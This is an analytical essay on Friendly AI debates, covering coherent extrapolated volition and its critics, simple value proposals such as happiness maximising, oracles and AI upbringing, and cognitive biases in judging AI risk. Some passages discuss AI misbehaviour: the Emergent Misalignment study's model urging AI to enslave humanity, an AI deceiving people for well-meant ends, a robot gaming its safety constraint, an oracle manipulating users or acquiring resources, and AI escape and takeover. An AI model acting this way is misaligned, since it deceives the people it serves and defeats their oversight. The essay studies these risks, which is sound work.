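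A commenter on *CEV*, an online post about coherence and extrapolation, thought that extrapolating further makes agreement harder, because people have very different ideas of who they would like to become. Yudkowsky had partly conceded this by noting that someone's wish to be a better person can increase their spread. Learning new facts should bring people closer when they disagree about facts, but helping people with different ideals become who they want to be may drive them apart. How much agreement remains depends on which kind of difference matters more, which nobody has measured.

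CEV's defenders reply that it needs much less agreement than critics assume. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) rejects the idea that everyone would have to agree on everything. According to Arbital, an AI could stop a paperclip maximizer from eating people, which nearly everyone would want, and leave people to choose their own pizza toppings.

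This makes CEV more plausible by having it do less. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that, without serious, coordinated efforts to reach the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would contain most of the achievable value. If so, an AI that only prevents disasters could leave most of that value unrealised, and people would still have to find the better futures themselves.

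Other recent critics question whether there is anything to converge on. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that an AI helps us discover, and argues that people have the "thick and particularistic morality" of their own cultures. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint, and plans for many actors with different goals. These are good reasons not to count on a detailed shared ideal, but they don't rule out agreement on a few things that almost every culture would want to prevent.

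### Many possible Freds

Even one person's volition may depend on how the AI extrapolates it. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) rewrote the story about Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie. The AI finds that she reminds him of his mother and that his other reasons are rationalisations. It predicts that Fred would reject the marriage if the resemblance attracted him less, and concludes that he doesn't really want it. Goertzel expected most people to be extremely wary of an AI that reasoned this way about them.

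He also pointed out that Fred could grow into many different people, and that averaging them means choosing a kind of average. To take invented numbers, suppose Fred's present feelings score the marriage at +6 and his ideals score it at −10. If *w* is the weight on his ideals, the total is

6(1 − w) − 10w = 6 − 16w.

If *w* is 0.3, the total is 1.2 and Fred "really" wants to marry Susie, but if *w* is 0.4, the total is −0.4 and he doesn't. Someone has to choose *w*, and they can't use Fred's volition to choose it without an earlier rule for working out what his volition is.

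Yudkowsky had seen this problem, and wrote that different reasonable starting points might all lead to the same final procedure, or to several, each best by its own standard. He was content with any of them if it led to a good place to live. This is a fair answer if every reasonable starting point has tolerable results, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the outcome comes from humanity alone.

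Goertzel offered some indirect evidence that a series of small changes to beliefs can add up to a large one. In experiments with a reasoning program, he began with inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time. The program sometimes ended up with a very different set, even when there was a consistent set close to the original. He acknowledged that this isn't quite the same as CEV.

Goertzel's alternative was to combine people's current goals and beliefs. An AI would look for a set that is logically consistent, compact, similar on average to what people already hold, and well supported by evidence. This also requires choices about averages and weights, as Goertzel readily admitted. A commenter on *A review of proposals toward safe AI* objected that it would preserve people's wishes for other groups to die. Better evidence might remove hatreds that rest on false beliefs, but the method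 cannot remove a hatred that is widely shared and consistent, a problem extrapolation was supposed to solve.

Goertzel also complained that Fred should discover his feelings for Susie himself, because growing past one's illusions is part of being human. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wanted CEV to provide "emergency first aid" and a few background rules, and to leave people to work out their own philosophies. An AI limited in this way should not decide whom Fred marries.

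### Who gets included

CEV starts from all humans now alive. The Arbital entry argues that if leaving out other animals is a mistake, people's extrapolated wishes can correct it later. Including animals could be harder to undo, since extrapolated animals might want something terrible. But the entry notes that the same reasoning would let the builders extrapolate only themselves. It therefore adds the political argument that living people can object to a project that ignores them and that "everyone alive" is a simple group to agree on.

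A commenter on the entry thought the choice of this group was less obvious. A rich person might want votes weighted by present influence, while someone with many children might want votes for future generations. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural solution is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal votes would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so the aim of preventing conflict is a reason to favour people who are already powerful. It also isn't clear that fairness justifies counting only the humans now alive.

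Including everyone also means including people with terrible wishes. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004 that if 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. The later Arbital entry proposes a further check for such cases:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone, and separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project.
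2. The contributors' extrapolated volition votes yes or no on the result for everyone.
3. If it votes no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' volition votes again, and the AI shuts down if the answer is still no.

This gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, a limited form of the privilege CEV was meant to avoid. The entry's defence is that people who would happily disregard others can't complain when others treat them the same way.

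A small minority could also be dangerous if the AI settles disagreements by bargaining. The entry had suggested Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each view has limited influence to spend on the decisions it cares about most. Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in the version where, if bargaining fails, the AI picks one person at random as dictator. Suppose 1% of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is a hundred times as bad as a heaven is good. For the other 99%, the value of letting the bargaining fail is

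0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

A future with nothing in it is worth 0, which is better. The majority would therefore gain by giving the minority everything in exchange for not being tortured. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point. A different bargaining rule could avoid the problem, but the builders would have to choose it before they knew anyone's extrapolated wishes.

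### Could anyone compute it?

Goertzel doubted that anyone could implement CEV in the near future. Yudkowsky agreed that ordinary programming was hopeless for the task and wanted a generally intelligent AI to do it. But an AI that models people in enough detail might create simulations that are themselves people.

He replied that the AI wouldn't need to predict each individual. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree to something, just as a pollster can predict an election without knowing how any one person will vote. That could be enough for emergency measures. He still worried that a ban on conscious simulations would bias the predictions, perhaps about which simulations are conscious, and wrote "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

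*Position* (2026) objects that under CEV, an AI cannot know what is correct until the whole extrapolation problem is solved. It proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. People can also already check an AI's accuracy and competence against the world. The paper warns that an AI following CEV might deceive people for well-meant reasons if it concluded that idealised humans would approve. A fixed requirement of honesty would prevent this, but the proposed minimum would itself be a short list of commandments, and if one of them were wrong, people's extrapolated wishes could not override it.

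The Arbital entry acknowledges that even phrases like "know more" are complicated and depend on values. Builders might first need to make an AI that understands what they mean, and then ask it to carry out CEV. The entry recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal, and suggests it for a project's second AI, after a first one with a limited task. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to think about it.

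## Simple proposals and the replies to them

Many readers of Overcoming Bias thought Friendly AI didn't need anything as elaborate as CEV. In *Fake Utility Functions* (December 2007), Yudkowsky quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had noticed that groups are most likely to propose solutions immediately when a problem is very hard. Yudkowsky thought this was happening with Friendly AI. In 2007 and 2008 he answered the most popular quick solutions, usually by challenging an assumption their supporters hadn't noticed they were making.

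### One principle is enough

The most common suggestion was to give the AI a single great principle, such as maximising happiness. Such a principle would give the AI a way to settle conflicts between other values, and has sometimes helped people correct moral mistakes. Yudkowsky agreed that legislators who outlawed oral sex would have done better to care only about whether people enjoyed it.

Yudkowsky's reply, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (November 2007), starts with a conversation he had with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery, because they would be more fun than the work. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them, and each man's view surprised the other.

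Yudkowsky argued that people can want happiness without wanting *only* happiness. Someone who takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post wants to be rid of the headache, but may care more about the post. All values reduce to happiness only if happiness is the only result that matters in every decision. He cared about both the feeling and what the feeling was about. He saw no value in a screensaver that shows beautiful pictures in a room nobody enters, and he didn't want to feel the joy of a discovery that nobody had made.

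Some commenters defended the principle by broadening the definition of happiness. One reasoned that if someone values a thing that other people don't, valuing it must make him happy. Another defined happiness as the feeling people get when their strongest desires are satisfied. A third replied that this definition is circular if happiness is also the only way to measure those desires. He added that lottery winners satisfy many desires but don't seem to stay happier as a result.

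Accepting the consequences is more consistent. One reader said that he valued only happiness, though not just his own. Another asked if he would welcome a dementia that made him slightly happier and nobody else less happy. The first reader could say yes, and Yudkowsky's dislike of the pills wouldn't refute him, since it shows only what Yudkowsky wants. But an AI would apply the principle to everybody, including the people who would say no.

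Yudkowsky also met people who wanted an AI to maximise complexity. When he asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, they said that the AI would see how complex the relationship was and encourage it. He pointed out that the AI would also check whether anything else was more complex. Their answer also showed that they didn't value complexity most, because they defended it by saying that it leads to parental love.

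He took some of the blame. He had used "supergoal" to mean the parent of another goal in a chain, but some readers took it to mean "the greatest goal of all" and went looking for it.

One commenter on the same post made a proposal that is harder to dismiss. The AI would follow a single principle, to interpret instructions correctly, much like "Do What I Mean". Others replied that understanding an instruction requires modelling the mind of the person who gave it, which they thought was harder than learning morality. Language models have made this objection much weaker, though the builders would still have to give the AI the goal of interpreting instructions correctly.

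### A good result described in general words

A related mistake is to imagine a series of events that ends well and give the AI one of those events as its goal. In *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness* (30 August 2008), Yudkowsky guessed that people who wanted to reinforce an AI with human smiles were doing this. He supposed they reasoned that if an AI helps people, they will be happier and smile more, so an AI whose goal is smiles should help people.

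People plan like this all the time, and it usually works. A manager can pay a bonus for sales without knowing what each salesperson will say to a customer, because the manager knows roughly what salespeople can do and can dismiss one who forges orders.

The next day, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky wrote that such plans fail because of the problems behind the molecular smiley faces and the fragility of value, and that moral categories don't have the boundaries a mind would draw for prediction alone. An AI that pursued only some human values might leave people "happy all day in a little jar". A commenter restated the happiness principle by asking why we shouldn't just accept that outcome.

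The point about categories depends on how the AI gets its concepts. Grouping things by whether humans approve of them helps a model predict human writing, because people's approval affects what they write next. It wouldn't help an AI that studies only physical things such as stars and steel. Even perfectly human concepts wouldn't make up for a goal that left something out.

### Intelligence leads to morality

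Some people thought it unnecessary to choose a goal for the AI. If moral questions have true answers, a mind far more intelligent than ours should be better at finding them, and imposing our own values might only get in its way. This view has some historical support, since people who know more have often abandoned the cruelties of their ancestors.

Yudkowsky parodied the argument in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (August 2008). The Pebblesorters care only about making correct heaps of pebbles, but can't say what makes a heap correct. They accept heaps of 23 and 29. A great leader once built a heap of 91, and his descendants realized this was wrong. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19 and almost everyone gave in.

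The reader can work out that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles, so heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are incorrect. The Pebblesorters have noticed only that more intelligent creatures make better heaps, and that fish make none. They conclude that a superintelligence would never make a heap of 8, and start running algorithms at random until one becomes intelligent.

A commenter objected that a superintelligence would see at once that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, so if they told it to make "correct" heaps, it would make prime ones. This is true if they manage to give it that goal. But in the story they also expect an AI built to make heaps of 91 to notice its mistake and rewrite itself. Such an AI could understand primes and know that the Pebblesorters prefer them, and still make heaps of 91.

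Yudkowsky had once believed what the Pebblesorters believe. In his autobiographical posts of September 2008, he recalled having thought that the Singularity would be too smart to go wrong, provided humanity survived long enough to reach it. One of these posts, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, describes an argument he had been proud of in 1997. He had reasoned that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence will find it and act on it, and if life has none, nothing the AI does can matter. He concluded that we need to consider only the first case, in which all goes well.

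Yudkowsky later saw that this leaves out a third case, in which some futures are far better than others but a superintelligence can know this and not care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first case has a probability of 40%, the second 20% and the third 40%. The young Yudkowsky ignored the second case and didn't think of the third, so he was certain of success. If the third case is included and the second is still ignored, the chance of success is 40 / (40 + 40), or one half.

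*No Universally Compelling Arguments* (June 2008) gives his reasons for taking the third case seriously. A trillion bits can describe about 2 to the power of a trillion minds, so a claim about *all* minds has that many chances to be false. He then considers a mind as a physical object. If a transistor in it puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument, someone could build an almost identical mind with a tiny man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets it to −3 volts. The second mind will not accept the argument, however good it is.

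Yudkowsky also gave an example from probability, in which someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A common rule, due to Laplace, adds one to each count and gives the next ball a (4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 5/7 chance of being red. Another mind could start with different assumptions about the barrel, follow the laws of probability just as strictly, and arrive at 2/7. He wrote that taking away all a mind's assumptions leaves a rock, since evidence convinces only a mind that already has some way of learning from it.

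A fair reply is that most of these minds would never get anywhere. A mind that concludes it should drink poison because it wants to live will soon die. Some arguments, at least in mathematics, may convince every mind that can cope with a complicated world. But having to cope with such a world limits what a mind can believe much more than what it can want, since a mind that wants heaps of 91 can survive for a very long time.

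Another commenter, who leaned towards moral realism, wanted to teach the AI what humans think about right and wrong and let it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would run while doing this, and where that code would come from. The commenter replied that if people already knew the code, the AI would not be smarter than they are. This can't be quite right, because Deep Blue's programmers wrote code that found better chess moves than they could. But they knew what counted as winning, and nobody has an equally clear test for whether an answer in ethics is correct.

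Yudkowsky named Marc Geddes among the people who expected every AI to discover the moral principle they themselves held. Geddes replied on 1 September 2008 with *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks* (Geddes, 2008), a dialogue set around 2100 in which a superintelligence agrees with Geddes and corrects Yudkowsky, who has just been revived from cryonic suspension.

The philosopher Steve Petersen made a more careful case in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017). He accepted that human-friendly goals are too abstract to program with any confidence, and inferred that a superintelligence with complex goals would have to learn them. It would then have to reason about what its goals are. Petersen thought it would see that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, so this reasoning might turn out to be ethical.

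Petersen's argument doesn't apply to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, because it has no vague or conflicting aims to resolve. The argument applies better to an AI that begins with many such aims, as a model trained on human writing might. Even then, an agent can notice that the line between itself and others is blurred, as philosophers have long told people, without deciding to give others equal weight.

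### The AI will reject bad instructions

A similar hope is that the AI will read its own code, see that part of it is stupid or cruel, and refuse to follow that part. The corresponding fear is that the AI will remove whatever makes it Friendly. Yudkowsky called this fear one of the three most common first reactions to Friendly AI, and answered both the hope and the fear in *Ghosts in the Machine* (June 2008).

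The code is the AI, as he put it in his 2008 chapter, so a refusal to obey can only come from the code itself. He wrote that people instead imagine programming an AI is like giving orders to a servant, as if a small ghost inside the machine read the program and decided whether to obey. He quoted a programming tutor's story about a student whose code printed the total price of some apples and carrots before calculating it. The student protested that the right order was obvious and the computer should rearrange the lines.

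A commenter pointed out that in a functional programming language, the computer could do just that. Yudkowsky's point still holds, because somebody had to design the language that way. But the example shows that a computer with the right machinery can do the "obvious" thing without a ghost.

Other commenters defended the pessimists. One imagined a robot with the rule "if you see a human, don't exert big forces on it". While planning how to push a heavy object, the robot finds that it can adjust its vision until it no longer recognises the human in the way. Planning programs are good at finding such loopholes, so people who worry that an AI will get rid of its constraints can be right even though the AI has no wish to be free. Yudkowsky's answer works only if an AI's goals and constraints agree, as they do in the design he was assuming.

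### A kind upbringing

Some people proposed raising an AI as parents raise a child. Rini (2017) later put this idea attractively in *Raising good robots*, writing that people already know how to teach morals to alien intelligences and call it parenting.

In July 2008 Yudkowsky replied with a story he had heard about a science fiction show. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pull off the lever that makes it do so, and fit the lever to their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. He called this the "detached lever fallacy". He argued that kindness and discipline are levers that work on a human child because they are connected to machinery that evolution built. People overlook the machinery because all children have it, but its absence would be obvious in a lizard sent to college.

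He supported this with a rule from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather is more complicated than one that always has thick fur, since it also needs a way to sense the cold. Similarly, an AI that becomes kind only if its parents are kind would be harder to design than one that is kind however it is raised. Loving parents would not change a paperclip maximizer's goal, and anyone who can't build an AI that is always kind can't build one that becomes kind in response to its parents.

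The rule has exceptions. One commenter noted that a program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply any two except 6 and 13. A general method handles each new case without any additions. An AI with a general ability to learn from people might therefore pick up their attitudes without extra machinery, and preventing this might even take extra work.

Hanson wrote in the comments that treating an AI just like a human child would certainly not suffice. But he asked whether Yudkowsky could agree that the grown AI would depend on the environment it was raised in. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that it would depend on how the programmers had made the young AI respond to that environment.

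Goertzel was the best-known supporter of teaching AI systems good values. He called Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But he doubted that anyone would prove an AI Friendly before building it, so he aimed to make Friendliness more likely instead. In 2012 he and Joel Pitt published *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They wanted developers to give an AI the ability to acquire ethical knowledge, then teach it ethics through plenty of interaction suited to its stage of development. They also wanted its first steps in self-improvement to be slow, with many people involved.

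Goertzel did consider the mechanism, and he differed from Yudkowsky mainly in how much uncertainty he would accept. A bias towards Friendliness is worth having if people can correct the AI when it fails, but it is much less reassuring if they cannot recover from the first failure.

### Models trained on human examples

In his replies about ghosts and upbringing, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's machinery themselves. He asked whether they were really going to write, line by line, the code that would make an AI resent its low status and plot rebellion. A language model can pick up resentment from human writing, just as it can pick up retaliation, without anyone coding it.

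*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, shows that a small set of training examples can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave malicious advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model gave none. The effect went away when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class.

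This is awkward for the detached lever argument. The researchers changed only what they showed the model, and its behaviour changed in areas unrelated to code. The reason for an act also made a difference, as it might with a child. Yudkowsky's more careful statement still holds, since the model reacted this way because of how its earlier training had shaped it. But the builders hadn't designed or predicted that reaction.

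The result gives little support to the upbringing proposal either. A parent usually has some idea which experiences will harm a child. Here the harm came from a set of coding exercises, and the same model also gave many ordinary answers to the selected questions.

People who still use the comparison argue about who the parents are. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a 2026 review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, compares the engineers who train a model to parents who shape a young child's basic values, and the companies that deploy it to parents of an older child. It treats users as only the community around the child. The reviewer thought the book read like the work of an absentee parent who blames the environment.

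Others have treated Yudkowsky's point about machinery as a research plan. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* comes from a researcher who has spent years trying to understand how human social drives work, in order to build something like them into an AI. If that succeeded, the AI might respond to a kind upbringing.

The ghost argument is also partly out of date. A language model will usually notice that the student's program prints its total too early, and it can object to a cruel instruction. It does this because of its training, so Yudkowsky was right that there is no ghost. But he also expected an AI to miss everything its programmers hadn't deliberately programmed it to notice, and that was true only of the kind of AI he had in mind.

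### An AI that only answers questions

One proposal is to build an AI that only answers questions, called an *oracle*, because it might be safer than one that acts in the world. One commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined an oracle in a closed room, receiving scientific problems on slips of paper. It might describe a superweapon if somebody asked, but a human would have to build and use the weapon.

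Yudkowsky disputed the idea that an oracle has no goals. According to *Oracle AI*, an online encyclopedia entry, he argued that every oracle would behave like an agent with its own goals. Almost any hard question has far more wrong answers than right ones. To find a right one, the system has to decide what to investigate and how to think about it, which makes it an optimization process. If more computing power would improve its answers, it has a reason to get more. The same year, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful.

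The answers can be dangerous too. Someone who asks for a protein with certain properties is asking for a plan, and may not be able to tell that the protein would also do something terrible. The humans outside the room can prevent this only if they understand what they are about to build.

Commenters on *Dreams of Friendliness* made two good points. One asked why the system had to improve itself, when it could gather data and find relationships that people had missed, and people could make any improvements themselves. Another thought an oracle would be useful for checking the plans for a more ambitious Friendly AI, because a bug that would be fatal in the final system might not be fatal in the oracle, and the oracle might point it out.

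Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom later studied the question at length. According to the same entry, they considered physical barriers, ways of measuring an oracle's accuracy, and the danger that it might manipulate the people who talk to it. They cautiously concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that is free to act. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which was only that an oracle isn't safe by default.

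His argument that answering takes goals is weaker for a language model than for the AI he imagined. Most of the search for good answers happens during training, when an algorithm adjusts the model repeatedly until it predicts text well. The finished model can then answer many questions without choosing what to investigate. But this doesn't apply to a model trained to plan its own research and use tools, because that model chooses its next steps. The proposal also fails if people don't stick to it, and once an oracle can explain how to do a job, connecting it to the tools for that job is an obvious next step.

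### Would one AI's values decide everything?

All these arguments matter most if a single AI gets its way everywhere, which Hanson thought unlikely. In *What Core Argument?*, a post from near the end of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he wrote that he was being asked to believe that one AI would grow within about a week from something unimportant into something that could take over the world. He guessed this meant some sixty doublings of its ability, about one every three hours, and he knew of nothing in the history of technology or economic growth that came close. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much AI projects would share their advances. Hanson expected projects that traded ideas and parts to do better than a project working alone, so that no single one would get far ahead.

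In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that people don't need an AI to have exactly the right values, just as they don't need their neighbours to. He compared living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retired person has few skills to offer and mostly wants the country to respect property. Hanson thought humans could do well even in a very strange world if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect humans.

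If others would stop an AI when it misbehaved, a simple proposal such as raising it with roughly decent values could be good enough. But the law protects retired people partly because everyone else expects to grow old. Robots wouldn't expect to become human, and they might find a way to keep the peace among themselves with laws that didn't protect humans.

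## Biases in the people who judge the risk

Dawes's remark about groups that rush to solutions also appears in Yudkowsky's other chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, titled *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). Yudkowsky argued there that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, because even reckless scientists and greedy companies need a world to pursue their aims in, and that if the Earth is destroyed, "it will probably be by mistake".

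On this view, errors of judgement are a cause of failure, like errors in code. In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky imagined a button that would cause a global catastrophe. Few people would press it knowingly, but someone might press it if they were confident it did something else. He advised readers to start with the biases chapter, because many biases get worse when people are hurried, distracted or short of information, and reliable information about advanced AI was very scarce.

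### Two mistakes about AI

Yudkowsky begins the AI chapter by claiming that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". AI researchers had a reputation for making huge promises and failing to keep them, and most people concluded that AI is hard. Yudkowsky argued that difficulty alone didn't explain the broken promises, because building a star from hydrogen is also hard and astronomers don't promise to do it. He thought AI was unusual because people so easily believe they know far more about it than they do.

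Some early researchers expected layered neural networks to be intelligent. Yudkowsky compared them to alchemists, who expected their recipes to turn lead into gold because they wanted gold. He feared that later researchers might reason the same way about friendliness, combining algorithms that work into a system they did not deeply understand and still expecting it to be friendly. If they knew they did not understand the system, their ignorance would not in itself be deadly.

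People also underestimate how much intelligence can do. The word makes them think of Einstein, when they should be thinking of what separates humans from other animals. So they imagine an AI that is brilliant at chess and mathematics but not at persuasion or long-term strategy. They may think a gun beats intelligence, forgetting that people needed intelligence to invent guns. Yudkowsky feared that someone who made this mistake would build a powerful AI without caring enough about what it did. Such a person might also overlook AI as a possible solution to other global risks.

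*My Childhood Role Model* shows two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On the second, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are close together near the left, and the line continues far to the right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be much further to the right. A commenter, bob unwin9, suggested separating automatic abilities from deliberate reasoning. Einstein and the village idiot both learned a language without lessons, understand what other people want and believe, and know roughly how objects move. They may be close together in these abilities but far apart in deliberate reasoning, such as physics.

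A single line also can't show a mind with very uneven abilities. Deep Blue, for example, was far better than Einstein at chess but worse than a mouse at almost everything else. The diagram is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human genius is the upper limit, but it doesn't show how soon a machine will surpass human genius, or at which tasks.

### Availability, hindsight and rare events

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, subjects thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths that two newspapers reported. People's errors correlated strongly with the newspapers' selective coverage (0.85 for one and 0.89 for the other).

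Yudkowsky inferred that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody can remember an example. People who live on flood plains make a similar mistake when they treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst one possible. The cleverest minds anyone has met are human, so people may also treat the cleverest human as the limit of intelligence. But in the newspaper study, people overestimated rare causes of death that made the news, so they might also overestimate the risk of a machine killing everyone, because it makes a good story.

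*Hindsight bias* makes past events look more predictable than they were. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) based an experiment on a lawsuit over a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. They told subjects that the city was negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10%. Among subjects who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought no precautions were necessary. Among those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent. In a third group, explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% called it negligent.

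Hindsight bias can make the next disaster look easy to prevent. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, people could see that the warnings about its seals mattered. To prevent the disaster without hindsight, engineers would have had to address every warning that looked just as serious.

The investor and writer Nassim Taleb blamed availability and hindsight for people's failure to prepare for what he calls Black Swans, rare events with enormous effects. Yudkowsky gave the example of an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2%. Its average result is

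0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = −$10.20.

Yet someone who makes this investment 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing a loss. Similarly, an AI may have behaved well in every test so far because the tests rarely or never include the situation in which it is dangerous.

### The conjunction fallacy

A detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, although adding details can't make a story more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which they described a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first statement can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

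The students might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman ruled out this explanation with an experiment about a die that had four green faces (G) and two red ones (R). They asked 125 students to pick a sequence, and offered $25 to anyone whose sequence came up within 20 rolls. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR, and 65% chose GRGRRR. That sequence is RGRRR with a green roll in front, so it can't appear unless RGRRR does. Starting from any roll, the shorter sequence has a 6 in 729 chance and the longer one has a 4 in 729 chance.

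Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that both this would happen and the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities.

Yudkowsky used these results to criticize reassuring arguments that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of these could be fatal. People tend to overestimate the chance that many things will all go right. For instance, seven independent safeguards that each work 90% of the time will all work only 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the time.

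The same point applies to stories of disaster. An AI that escapes, invents a weapon and kills everyone is easier to picture than "some AI disaster", but necessarily less probable. Yudkowsky answered that extinction is *disjunctive*, meaning it could happen in any of several ways, including ways nobody has thought of.

An AI catastrophe requires several conditions, such as an AI with the wrong goals, the power to act on them and no successful correction, but each condition could come about in more than one way. Suppose there are three conditions with three possible routes to each, and that all the routes are independent and have a probability of 30%. A particular story that follows one route to each condition has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. The chance that all three conditions hold by some route is (1 − 0.7³)³, or about 28%. So a vivid story can be very unlikely even when the general danger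 is considerable. But it's easy to invent more routes, and they raise the total probability only if they are real possibilities.

### Anchoring and the affect heuristic

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to whatever number or idea came first. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 15 and 45% for those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the number was irrelevant. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

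Yudkowsky thought films could anchor people's ideas about AI in the same way. Journalists who mention the *Terminator* films know they are fiction, but write as if those events had happened once and could happen again. He called this "generalization from fictional evidence".

This criticism also applies to Yudkowsky's own side. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, complained that he and Nate Soares often resort to "fairy tales, parables, and science fiction" in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It conceded that they have little choice when writing about a machine that doesn't exist yet. A parable can explain an argument without being offered as evidence for it. But if stories influence even people who know they are fiction, as Yudkowsky argued, his readers may be more convinced than the argument justifies.

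The *affect heuristic* is the use of a general good or bad feeling to answer a more specific question. Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Information about risks that made the risk look higher also made the benefit look lower, even though it didn't mention benefits. Likewise, information that made the benefit look higher made the risk look lower. This inverse relationship became much stronger when people had to judge under time pressure.

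Yudkowsky thought he had made this mistake himself. He had once expected AI to bring the largest benefits of any technology and felt no anxiety about it, while he worried about engineered viruses, from which he expected smaller benefits. After studying AI in more detail, he still expected it to bring the largest benefits, but he also thought it the most dangerous technology. The same heuristic could make someone who dislikes AI companies believe their products are both useless and deadly.

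### Scope neglect

In a 1993 study, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Three groups got the same question with different numbers of birds:

| Birds saved each year | Average amount people would pay |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

People may picture one exhausted bird covered in oil and choose an amount based on how the image makes them feel. Other researchers suggested that people pay for the satisfaction of having done something good, or that they have a fixed amount in mind for the environment and give it in answer to any such question. If either of these suggestions is right, the amounts are a poor measure of how people value birds.

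Each group also saw only one number. The answers are inconsistent across groups, but nobody in the study had to say that 200,000 birds were worth only $8 more than 2,000. This matters for applying the result to AI, because people who decide between risks can compare them side by side.

The effect also appears with human lives, but its strength varies. Carson and Mitchell (1995) found that people would pay $3.78 to remove a small risk from drinking water and $15.23 to remove one about 600 times as large, an increase of only about $4 for each tenfold increase in risk. Baron and Greene (1996) varied the number of lives by a factor of ten and found that this made no difference.

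Yudkowsky suspected that people stop treating deaths as deaths when the number is large enough. Someone who would never hurt a child may say that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive. He called this an anecdotal observation and pointed out that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about human extinction.

Multiplying the number of deaths by their probability would correct for scope neglect, but nobody has a reliable probability for AI. If one person puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and another at 10%, their estimates of expected deaths will differ by a factor of a hundred.

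### Overconfidence

Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked people to estimate quantities such as total American egg production, and to give a range they were 98% sure contained the answer. The true value was outside the range on 426 of 1,000 questions, when it should have been outside on about 20. In a second experiment, training and feedback reduced the error rate from 34% to 19%, still far above 2%.

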